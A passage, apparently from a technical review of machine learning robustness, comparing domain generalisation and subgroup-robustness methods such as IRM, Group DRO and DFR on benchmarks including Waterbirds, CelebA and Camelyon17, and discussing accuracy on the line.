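| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |

Three methods scored above zero under diversity shift and two did under correlation shift, but none did under both. RSC and MMD scored +2 under diversity shift and −1 under correlation shift, while VREx and Group DRO scored −1 under diversity shift and +1 under correlation shift.

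These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because the scoring rule ignores the size of a difference. MMD scored −1 on Terra Incognita, where it was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than standard training, and +1 on PACS, where it was 0.2 points more accurate. Its average accuracy was worse than standard training's under diversity shift (69.7% against 70.5%) and better under correlation shift (68.5% against 63.1%), the opposite of the pattern in its scores. The rule also ignores uncertainty in the result of the method being compared with standard training. Standard training had a standard error of 0.0 on PACS after rounding, so CORAL scored +1 there with a lead of 0.1 points and a standard error of 0.6.

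The positive scores for VREx and Group DRO come only from Coloured MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, neither method differed from standard training by more than the standard error. Coloured MNIST has two labels, so a model that ignored the image would be right about half the time. MMD's accuracy of 50.7% is therefore no better than guessing, and Group DRO's 32.5% is worse.

Group DRO could not have done much better with the domains as its groups. In the worst training domain, colour predicts the wrong label for 20% of the images and the digit does so for 25%, so minimising the worst loss still favours colour. VREx can do better because the error from using colour differs between the two training domains, while the error from using the digit is the same in both.

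IRM had the highest accuracy on Coloured MNIST, 60.2%, but did not clearly beat standard training on the more realistic datasets. It was 1.8 points worse on CelebA and 1.2 points better on NICO, a difference within the standard error. Ye and colleagues tuned the models for Coloured MNIST and CelebA on the test domain, because training-domain validation would have favoured models that relied on the misleading cue. Their results on these two datasets therefore show what each method can do with the right settings, which a developer could not count on finding.

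Some of the differences attributed to diversity shift may come from label shift. The methods differed most on Terra Incognita, and Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that its class rates differ greatly between locations. On Camelyon17, all but one of the 16 methods scored between 93.5% and 95.5%, so there is little difference between methods to explain.

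The distinction between the two shifts is still useful because it explains why IRM and VREx do well on Coloured MNIST but gain nothing on PACS. A penalty on unstable relations works only if the relation between a feature and the label differs across training domains, so it does not help when the problem is a style that occurs only in the test domain.

### Linked, rare and unseen attributes

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, studied a similar distinction with more control over the data. They describe each image by attributes such as shape and colour, and one attribute serves as the label. A shift changes how often each combination of attributes occurs, while images with a given combination look the same in training and test data. In the test data, every combination is equally common. The training data depart from this in one of three ways:

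- Under spurious correlation, the label and another attribute tend to occur together. For example, most hearts are red and most squares are blue.
- Under low-data drift, some values of an attribute are rare. For example, there are only a few red shapes of any kind.
- Under unseen data shift, some values never occur in training, although the other values of that attribute vary enough for a model to learn to ignore it.

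Spurious correlation corresponds to correlation shift, and unseen data shift to diversity shift. Low-data drift lies between the two, because the training data contain every value but may include too few examples of some. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which adopts these definitions, describes an extreme spurious correlation in which the training data contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. These images don't indicate whether the label refers to shape or colour. Wiles and colleagues avoid this problem by adding varying numbers of images without the correlation.

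They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. Four contain images of simple objects, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The best method depended on the shift. CycleGAN did best under spurious correlation. This network learns to change one attribute of an image, such as the colour, and leave the rest alone, so it can produce the missing blue hearts and red squares. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift. Pretraining and standard image augmentation were the most consistent under unseen data shift.

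Domain generalisation methods such as IRM, CORAL and DANN gave limited gains, mostly under low-data drift and unseen data shift, and were rarely much better than ordinary augmentation. DANN was generally the best of the more complex methods. In Ye and colleagues' tests, however, it scored −2 under diversity shift and −3 under correlation shift.

Wiles and colleagues present their results as evidence of progress over standard training, in contrast to DomainBed. The two studies agree more than this suggests, because they use different baselines. Wiles and colleagues count pretraining and augmentation as methods and compare them with a network that uses neither. DomainBed's baseline includes both on all but its two digit datasets, so it already contains the techniques that helped most in Wiles and colleagues' study.

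The results also varied within a single kind of shift. Pretraining was the best method for unseen data shift on the simple images but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17. Targeted augmentation does well on Camelyon17, so the benefit of augmentation seems to depend on whether the changes resemble the differences between real domains.

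The results also depended on the choice of label. On a dataset of coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the label was the colour, but not to unseen colours when the label was the shape. The two tasks use the same images and the same kind of shift, so knowing the kind of shift is not enough to predict which problems will be hard. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet choose the best method from the dataset alone.

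### Features that match only in training

Galstyan and colleagues looked inside the models to find out where generalisation fails. They treat a model as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier and measure four error rates:

1. the model's error on the training domains;
2. the lowest error on the test domains that any linear classifier could reach with the model's features;
3. the error on the test domains of the linear classifier that works best for the training and test domains together;
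4. the model's actual error on the test domains.

Each error rate is normally at least as high as the one before it, and the increases show what went wrong. A large increase from 1 to 2 means the features do not separate the classes in the new domain. An increase from 2 to 3 means the features do separate them, but in a different way from the training domains. An increase from 3 to 4 means a suitable classifier existed and training did not find it. Measuring errors 2 and 3 requires labels from the new domain, so these comparisons can diagnose a failure but cannot guide training.

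They applied it to a modified Coloured MNIST with three digits. Each domain has its own random colour for each digit, so the test colours never occur in training. This makes the shift closer to diversity shift than in the red and green version. Galstyan and colleagues also checked whether a linear classifier could tell from the features which domain an image came from.

For all the methods, including standard training, a domain classifier could not tell the training domains apart but easily recognised images from new domains, so the features were invariant only across the training domains. Error on the new domains was usually above 80%, worse than guessing at random among the three digits. The features still contained the information needed to identify the digits, because a linear classifier trained on the new domain could separate them almost perfectly. Matching features across the training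 domains had therefore succeeded, but it did not make the model work on new domains.

One exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the domain. At the right strength, the penalty made the features match in new domains too, which lowered the error there to 9%. With a weaker penalty the error stayed above 70%, and with a stronger one the features lost the information needed to recognise the digits.

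Camelyon17 showed a different pattern. Features from different hospitals became harder to tell apart during training, including those from hospitals the model had not seen. But the features also became worse at separating tumours from healthy tissue at the new hospitals, and this was the largest source of error for the better models. How well the features matched across hospitals did not correlate with the error at new hospitals.

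Galstyan and colleagues then took a network that another group had pretrained on ImageNet without labels, kept its features fixed and trained only the linear classifier. With standard training, the error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, although the features clearly differed between hospitals. IRM and Group DRO did no better, with errors of 8.1% and 7.8%. This shows that a model can generalise without invariant features. The improvement may have come from the pretraining rather than from fixing the features, since the comparison model was not pretrained.

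### When a misleading feature can be removed

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when it is possible to separate stable features from unstable ones. In their linear model with normally distributed data, stable features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while the strength of the relation between unstable features and the label can vary. If that strength is the same in all the training domains, no amount of data is enough to identify the stable features. Coloured MNIST would meet this condition if both training domains had the same share of exceptions, and colour would then look as reliable as the digit.

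The domains must also differ in enough ways. Domains that differ only along one direction cannot be used to identify an unstable feature that varies along another. The differences between E domains can span at most E − 1 directions, so Zhou and colleagues' condition for identifying the stable features needs at least one more domain than there are unstable features. Coloured MNIST meets this condition, with two training domains and one unstable feature. PACS has three training domains when the fourth is used for testing, which is too few if drawings differ from photographs in more than two ways, as they surely do. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes a linear model, which real images do not follow. Still, the contrast between the two datasets fits the results for IRM.

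When the domains do differ enough, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

$$\frac{k\,(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

where d is the total number of features, k is the number of stable ones and γ measures how much the unstable features differ between domains. Doubling γ has the same effect as quadrupling the number of examples or of domains. A few very different hospitals can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

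Even with enough data, finding the stable features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems where an exhaustive search would find these features, and prove that no fast algorithm can do so, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume. This is a worst case, and they list conditions under which fast methods work, for example when the unstable features' correlations with the label differ clearly between domains. They suggest that Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition, while the subtler shifts in DomainBed may not.

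Their image experiments support the theory less well than their simulations do. For CelebA and Waterbirds, they compared training domains that all had a strong spurious correlation with domains in which they had removed it. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% to 86% with IRM, but it also rose from 68% to 84% with standard training, which doesn't use differences between domains. Most of the improvement could therefore come from weakening the spurious correlation. On Coloured MNIST, IRM reached a worst-group accuracy of 61%, against 54% for standard training, even when the training domains did not differ at all, so some of its advantage there must come from something other than differences between domains.

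## Twenty training methods under four kinds of subgroup shift

Zhou and colleagues improved results on Waterbirds by removing the spurious correlation from the training data. Many methods for subpopulation shift leave the data unchanged and try to get the same benefit by giving rare groups more weight in training. Yang and colleagues tested how well this works in SubpopBench, a benchmark with 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods, including standard training, Group DRO, IRM, CORAL and several methods for rare classes.

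### Core features, attributes and classes

Yang and colleagues describe each input x by its core features, which indicate the label reliably, and its attributes a, which do not. In Waterbirds the bird supplies the core features and the background is the attribute. Bayes' rule, followed by the product rule above and below the line, gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}},a\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}},a)}\,P(y)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

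The core term measures how much more common these core features are in class y than overall. The attribute term is the same measure for the attribute, among inputs with the same core features. The class term is the overall frequency of class y.

Yang and colleagues treat the core term as the same in training and test data and attribute all shift to the other two. This is not quite exact, because P(x_core) is an average over the classes and changes with the class rates. The problem disappears when one compares two classes, y and y′, since the denominators cancel:

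$$\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y'\mid x)}=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y')}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid y',x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(y)}{P(y')}$$

Waterbirds shows how large these factors can be. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes, the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests and the water backgrounds are oceans and lakes. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of images in each group:

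| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The training data contain 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, so the prior odds of a waterbird are 0.30 to 1. A water background occurs with 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, which multiplies the odds by 19, to 5.7. A land background divides them by 19, to 0.016. In the test data, each background occurs with half the birds of each class, so the background should not change the odds. A model that has learned the training odds will therefore need very strong evidence from the bird itself to recognise a waterbird on a land background.

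Yang and colleagues define four basic shifts by what is uneven in the training data but not in the test data:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute is much more common with one class than with others, as in Waterbirds.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others, whatever the class.
- Class imbalance: some classes are much rarer than others. This is a form of label shift.
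- Attribute generalisation: some attribute values never occur in training, at least for some classes.

The first shift corresponds to Ye and colleagues' correlation shift. Attribute imbalance fits the formula less well. Suppose that 90% of the landbirds and 90% of the waterbirds were on land. The attribute term's numerator and denominator would then be equal for either background, so the term would be 1 and P(Y|X) would not depend on how rare water was. Pure attribute imbalance is therefore covariate shift, and it does harm because the model has few examples of the rare attribute to learn from. Yang and colleagues' explanation, that the imbalance makes a model less confident about inputs with the rare attribute, holds only if the attribute is also linked to the label.

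Three of the 12 datasets test attribute generalisation, which brings domain generalisation into a benchmark for subpopulation shift. Living17, one of the *BREEDS* datasets, has 17 classes of living things and tests on unseen subclasses. ImageNetBG trains on ordinary photographs in nine classes and tests on photographs with swapped backgrounds. NICO++, which other researchers built for domain generalisation, has 60 classes in six settings, such as grass, rock and water. Yang and colleagues removed from its training data every combination of class and setting with fewer than 75 images. This test is easier than one on a truly new domain, because a setting that is missing for one class still occurs with others in training.

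Six of the 12 datasets combine several shifts. In Waterbirds, which has three of the four, bird type is spuriously correlated with background, and land backgrounds and landbirds are each about three times as common in training as water backgrounds and waterbirds. Yang and colleagues assigned each dataset to its strongest shift and averaged results within each type, so the averages only roughly separate the effects. They measured the strength of the spurious correlation by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if attribute and label are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Waterbirds scores 0.67 and none of the nine other datasets they could measure exceeds 0.13, so Waterbirds is a clear but unusually strong example of spurious correlation.

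As with CivilComments, some of these shifts come only from scoring each group separately. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) notes that, of Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, only Waterbirds has a different mix of groups in its test data than in its training data. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of both the training and the test images.

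Descriptions differ even for Waterbirds. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), which uses a preprocessed version, says it probably has both covariate shift and label shift. In the standard version the label shift is tiny, since waterbirds make up 23.2% of training images and 22.2% of test images.

### Where the methods gained

For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained the best one three times. Their main results are for developers who have no group labels at all. Methods that need groups then use the classes instead, so Group DRO, for example, minimises the loss on the worst class. IRM, CORAL and MMD cannot run without group labels, which leaves 17 methods. LISA and Mixup have identical scores on every dataset because they differ only in LISA's use of group labels.

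The table gives worst-group accuracy for standard training and three other methods on eight of the datasets. CRT and DFR train a network in the standard way and then retrain its final layer on balanced data. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are datasets of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | CRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
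| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 66.2 |

The two X-ray datasets are useful to compare because both involve predicting whether a patient is free of disease. In CheXpert, one class makes up 90% of the training data, and balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy by over 30 points. In MIMIC-CXR, the larger class makes up 60%, and all three methods did slightly worse than standard training.

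Yang and colleagues then asked which part of the network benefits from balancing. They divided each network into a feature extractor and a final layer, the classifier, and trained each part either in the standard way or with rare groups (or classes) sampled or weighted more heavily. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training, in percentage points:

| Main shift in the dataset | Balancing the classifier | Balancing the feature extractor |
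|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Rebalancing the classifier helped a great deal under spurious correlation and class imbalance but did not help under the other two shifts. Balancing the feature extractor helped only under attribute imbalance, and the gain was small.

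Part of the failure under attribute generalisation comes from the datasets. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so methods can only balance the classes, which are already equally common. Weighting by class therefore gives every example the same weight, and its scores on both datasets are identical to those of standard training.

The missing group labels probably also contribute to the zero under attribute imbalance. In MultiNLI, only about 7% of the training examples contain negation words, but the three classes are equally common, so balancing the classes cannot help with the rare attribute. When Yang and colleagues gave the methods group labels, Group DRO reached 76.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.8% for standard training, and 74.4% on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 68.9%. But even with group labels, they found only small improvements overall under attribute imbalance and almost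 none under attribute generalisation.

### Why retraining one layer can be enough

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced DFR, or deep feature reweighting. It has two stages:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer, keep the rest of the network fixed, and train a new final layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

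They draw the balanced dataset for the second stage from the validation data. In Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 133 images, so a balanced set of four groups has 532. They train the layer on ten random balanced samples, using a penalty that lets it drop unneeded features, and average the results.

This can work only if the first stage produces features that describe the bird well. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives the worst-group accuracy.

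| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassified most of the images in its worst group. But it classified the birds almost perfectly when the backgrounds were removed. It had learned what the birds look like, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

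These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have started with suitable features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images, with an easy digit (0 or 1) above a harder image that determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training pairs, the features still contained nearly all the information needed to classify the harder image. The approach worked less well when the harder image was a photograph of a car or a truck and the digit always agreed with the label.

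DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, but it needed group labels for all the training images, while DFR needed them only for the validation images.

The same reasoning explains Yang and colleagues' results. Under spurious correlation, the network has useful core features, but its final layer relies on the wrong features. Under class imbalance, the final layer favours the common class, and a developer can also correct this by adjusting the outputs, as in the clinic example. Under attribute imbalance, the link between attribute and label may already be right, and the weakness is in features the network learned from too few examples. Under attribute generalisation, the features may fail to separate the classes when a new attribute appears, and the balanced dataset contains no examples from which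 the final layer could learn to compensate. Yang and colleagues therefore reject the general claim that features from standard training are good enough, and limit it to certain shifts.

Results with swapped backgrounds support this explanation. On ImageNetBG, DFR did slightly worse than standard training because the training images all have their original backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues used DFR on the same kind of test, but they had examples of the shift. They retrained the final layer on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, and accuracy rose substantially.

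But a few examples are not always enough. The NICO++ validation set includes combinations of class and setting that are missing from the training set, with up to 25 images of each. With group labels, DFR could train its final layer on these images, but its worst-group accuracy was 23.7%, against 37.6% for standard training. Its average accuracy was also lower, at 75.6% against 84.5%. A likely reason is that the new layer had to learn 60 classes from at most 8,726 images, while standard training used 62,657. The worst-group figures are also noisy, because each is the lowest of several hundred scores, most based on about 50 images.

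Better pretraining raised worst-group accuracy on NICO++ more than any of the training methods did. Yang and colleagues compared vision transformers pretrained on 1.2 million images, 14 million images and 3.6 billion Instagram images. With standard training afterwards, worst-group accuracy rose from 20% to 48% and then 50% on NICO++, and from 51.2% to 69.9% and then 82.7% on Waterbirds.

In the main comparison, DFR reaches 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels, but it in effect still receives the group information that this setting is supposed to withhold. The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of both backgrounds within each class, so balancing the classes there also balances the groups. CRT balances the classes in the training set, where the backgrounds are still uneven, and reaches only 76.3%. In CelebA, the validation set has the same shortage of blond men as the training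 set, and DFR's accuracy is 73.7% without group labels and 90.4% with them.

### Choosing when to stop without group labels

Methods that do not use group labels in training often use them in validation, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. For example, *ProME* (2026) constructs its own training groups but selects models using a validation set with group labels. Without such labels, developers commonly choose the model with the highest average accuracy, and earlier work found that this could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

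Yang and colleagues tested other ways of choosing when to stop training. They compared each with the ideal stopping point, the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test data. For five of the 14 criteria, the table gives the loss in worst-group accuracy compared with this ideal, in percentage points averaged over all 12 datasets.

| Stop at the point with | Loss in worst-group accuracy |
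|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 2.4 |
| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | 3.4 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 5.5 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best criterion on 10 of the 12 datasets. On CheXpert it lost 0.4 points, while overall accuracy lost 30.9.

Worst-class accuracy requires only class labels, which every validation set has. The accuracy on a class is an average of the accuracies on its groups, so a model that does badly on a whole class must do badly on at least one group in it. But a model can also do badly on a small group and still do well on the class. In the CelebA validation set, men make up 182 of the 3,056 blond people, so a model could misclassify all of them and still be 94% accurate on the blond class. In the Waterbirds validation set, misclassifying every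 waterbird over land would lower the accuracy on waterbirds to 50%. The criterion accordingly lost 5.0 points on CelebA and only 0.8 on Waterbirds. It can be a good substitute for group labels when the rare group is a large part of its class in the validation data, but it may completely miss a failure on a small group.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower precision on their worst class. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-group accuracy does not measure it. They give the example of medical diagnosis, where low precision can mean many false alarms.

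On CelebA with group labels, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the lowest precision fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. The test set has 2,660 blond people and 17,302 others. Counts reconstructed from the other scores show that standard training identified about 2,420 of the blond people and wrongly labelled about 740 others as blond. Group DRO identified about 2,550 and wrongly labelled about 1,600, so it found roughly 130 more blond people but produced more than 850 additional false positives.

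Unlike worst-group accuracy, precision depends on the class rates in the test data. If half the people in the test set were blond and the error rates stayed the same, the precision for "blond" would be about 91% with Group DRO and 95% with standard training. The drop in precision with Group DRO therefore looks large partly because blond people are rare in the test set.

This trade-off does not always occur, although Yang and colleagues call it fundamental. In their full Waterbirds results with group labels, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0% and the lowest precision from 60.7% to 77.5%. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can improve on CelebA by predicting "blond" more often, which also produces false positives, whereas relying less on the background in Waterbirds removes errors in both classes.

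Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also tended to get worse as worst-group accuracy rose. Adjusted accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, tended to rise with worst-group accuracy. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), which studies how to divide training data among groups, found the same relation between adjusted and worst-group accuracy. It uses adjusted accuracy as its main measure because a smooth average is easier to optimise than a minimum, and the changes it recommended also improved worst-group accuracy.

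Another omission is change within a group. Worst-group accuracy covers every possible mix of the groups, but only if the members of each group look the same in training and in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) broke this condition by changing the make-up of the minority groups, for example the species of bird in Waterbirds. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, one method had done slightly better than the paper's own on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 35% after the change.

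SubpopBench also considers only one attribute at a time. Yang and colleagues note that when a dataset has several spurious attributes, making a model rely less on one can make it rely more on another. They did not examine the effect of wrong labels either.

### Choosing a method from a description of the shift

If different shifts need different methods, a developer would like to choose the method from a description of the data. Wiles and colleagues had concluded that nobody could yet do this. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) tried to train a model to make the choice. Before the developer trains anything on a dataset, the model takes a description of it and predicts which of five methods will give the lowest worst-group error.

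The selector needs many datasets to learn from, so Jiang and Teney made them by resampling existing ones. They use three numbers to describe the shift in a dataset with two classes and two attribute values. With the Waterbirds groups as an example, let $n_{LW}$ be the number of landbirds on water, and so on for the other groups, and let n be the total. Then

$$d_{\text{sc}}=\frac{n_{LL}+n_{WW}}{n},\qquad d_{\text{ls}}=\frac{n_{LL}+n_{LW}}{n},\qquad d_{\text{cs}}=\frac{n_{LL}+n_{WL}}{n}$$

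The first is the share of images in which bird and background match, and it measures spurious correlation. The second is the share of landbirds, and it measures label shift, which Yang and colleagues call class imbalance. The third is the share of land backgrounds, and it measures what Jiang and Teney call covariate shift, which corresponds to attribute imbalance. A value of 0.5 means no shift of that kind. By these definitions, Waterbirds has values of 0.95, 0.77 and 0.74.

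The three values and the total determine the size of every group. For example,

$$n_{LL}=\frac{n}{2}\,\big(d_{\text{sc}}+d_{\text{ls}}+d_{\text{cs}}-1\big)$$

For 1,000 images with a spurious correlation of 0.9 and no other shift, the two matching groups have 450 images each and the other two have 50 each. Some combinations are impossible because they would need a negative number of images.

From CelebA, Jiang and Teney made 720 datasets of 200, 500 or 1,000 images. They used four pairs of label and attribute, such as an open mouth and lipstick, and 60 settings of the three values, half with a single shift and half with a mixture. On each dataset they trained a model with each of five methods:

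- standard training;
- Group DRO;
- oversampling, which repeats examples from small groups;
- undersampling, which discards examples from large groups;
- logit adjustment, which changes the loss so that the model has to separate rare groups by a wider margin.

A method counted as suitable if its worst-group error was within 5 percentage points of the lowest. The selector is a small neural network that takes as input the three shift values, the number of examples and a measure of how easy the attribute is to detect relative to the label. This measure was estimated from a pretrained network by comparing how tightly images cluster by attribute and by label.

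Jiang and Teney trained the selector on 80% of the CelebA datasets and tested it on the rest. They also tested it, without further training, on datasets made from MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table gives the average worst-group error with features from two pretrained networks.

| Choice of method | CelebA, ResNet18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
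|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always standard training | 57.8 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 35.6 |
| Always Group DRO | 52.5 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 33.4 |
| Always oversampling | 52.4 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 33.2 |
| Always logit adjustment | 53.1 | 41.4 | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Always undersampling | 49.8 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 28.3 |
| OOD-Chameleon | 47.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 | 27.2 |
| Perfect choice | 44.9 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 24.5 |

On CelebA with ResNet18, the selector picked a suitable method for 75% of the datasets. Its error was 47.7%, which was 2.1 points lower than the best single method's error. The largest possible reduction was 4.9 points. The selector also did better than any single method on MetaShift, so what it learned was not specific to photographs of faces. Similar tests on text gave similar results.

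The choice of method mattered, but the models still performed poorly. With two classes, random guessing has an expected error of 50% in every group. On CelebA with ResNet18, always undersampling is hardly better than that, and even a perfect choice of method is only about 5 points better. The datasets were small, some labels were vague (one was "oval face"), and the main experiments kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a linear classifier. When Jiang and Teney trained the whole network instead, the error was 34.8% with the selector and 32.3% with a perfect choice.

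Because the features were fixed, the comparison also cannot detect improvements in the feature extractor, the only part of the model that improved under attribute imbalance in SubpopBench. Every method used the same settings throughout. Jiang and Teney argue that tuning would require data from the test distribution, but Group DRO might have done better with other settings, since Sagawa and colleagues found that it depends heavily on regularisation.

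A decision tree chose almost as well as the neural network, with an error of 48.1% on CelebA with ResNet18, and its rules are readable. Jiang and Teney summarise them as follows:

- If the shift is mild, use standard training or oversampling.
- If the shift is severe and the dataset is small, use logit adjustment.
- If the shift is severe and the dataset is larger, use undersampling or Group DRO.

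The second and third rules follow from the fact that undersampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which must therefore have enough examples to learn from. For Waterbirds, with its severe correlation and 4,795 images, the options under these rules are undersampling and Group DRO. Undersampling would keep only 224 images, 56 from each group. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it nonetheless reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, against 91.4% for Group DRO and 74.9% for standard training. The advice is therefore sound in this case, although it does not determine which of the two to use.

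The trees differ between networks, which limits how general their rules are. With ResNet18, the most useful facts were the size of the dataset, the label shift and how easy the attribute was to detect. With CLIP, the strength of the spurious correlation mattered, but the size of the dataset did not. A linear selector did much worse than the tree, which suggests that the effects of the different shifts are not additive.

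To use the selector, a developer must know which attribute might mislead the model and, normally, its value for every training example. Jiang and Teney also tried inferring the attribute by clustering the images in each class. On CelebA, the share of suitable choices fell from 75.0% to 73.2% with ResNet18 and from 78.5% to 72.0% with CLIP. On MetaShift with ResNet18, it rose slightly. Clustering may work less well when the misleading attribute is subtle.

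The set-up allows only two classes and two attribute values, and every test set contains equal numbers of all four groups. Any imbalance in the training data is therefore a difference from the test data, so Jiang and Teney can measure the shift from the training data alone. A developer whose test data have a different mix could still aim for low worst-group error, as long as the groups stay the same. A new hospital or camera does not meet that condition, and the three shift values contain no information about how it will differ from the old ones. Jiang and Teney leave out attribute generalisation. They have not tested the selector on natural shifts such as those in WILDS, and they call doing so a crucial next step.

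## Test sets that hide the failures they were built to find

The comparisons so far assume that a benchmark's test data expose models that rely on spurious correlations. If the test data don't, a method that removes such correlations gains nothing on the benchmark, and standard training will look hard to beat regardless of how it would perform at a new hospital. One check is to train many different models and see whether those that do better on the training domains also do better on the test domains.

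### How researchers draw the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy.

Both axes use a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so on ordinary axes a relation that is straight among weak models has to bend among strong ones. The probit scale removes most of this bend.

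On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
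| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The shift still lowers accuracy, but in-distribution accuracy predicts by how much. Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, changing its settings or using as little as 1% of the training data changed its accuracy, but in-distribution and shifted accuracy kept the same linear relationship.

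Under some shifts, accuracy on the shifted data did not closely follow a linear trend with in-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, and averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. The linear fit in the last row of the table is also imprecise.

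### The case for relying on ordinary accuracy

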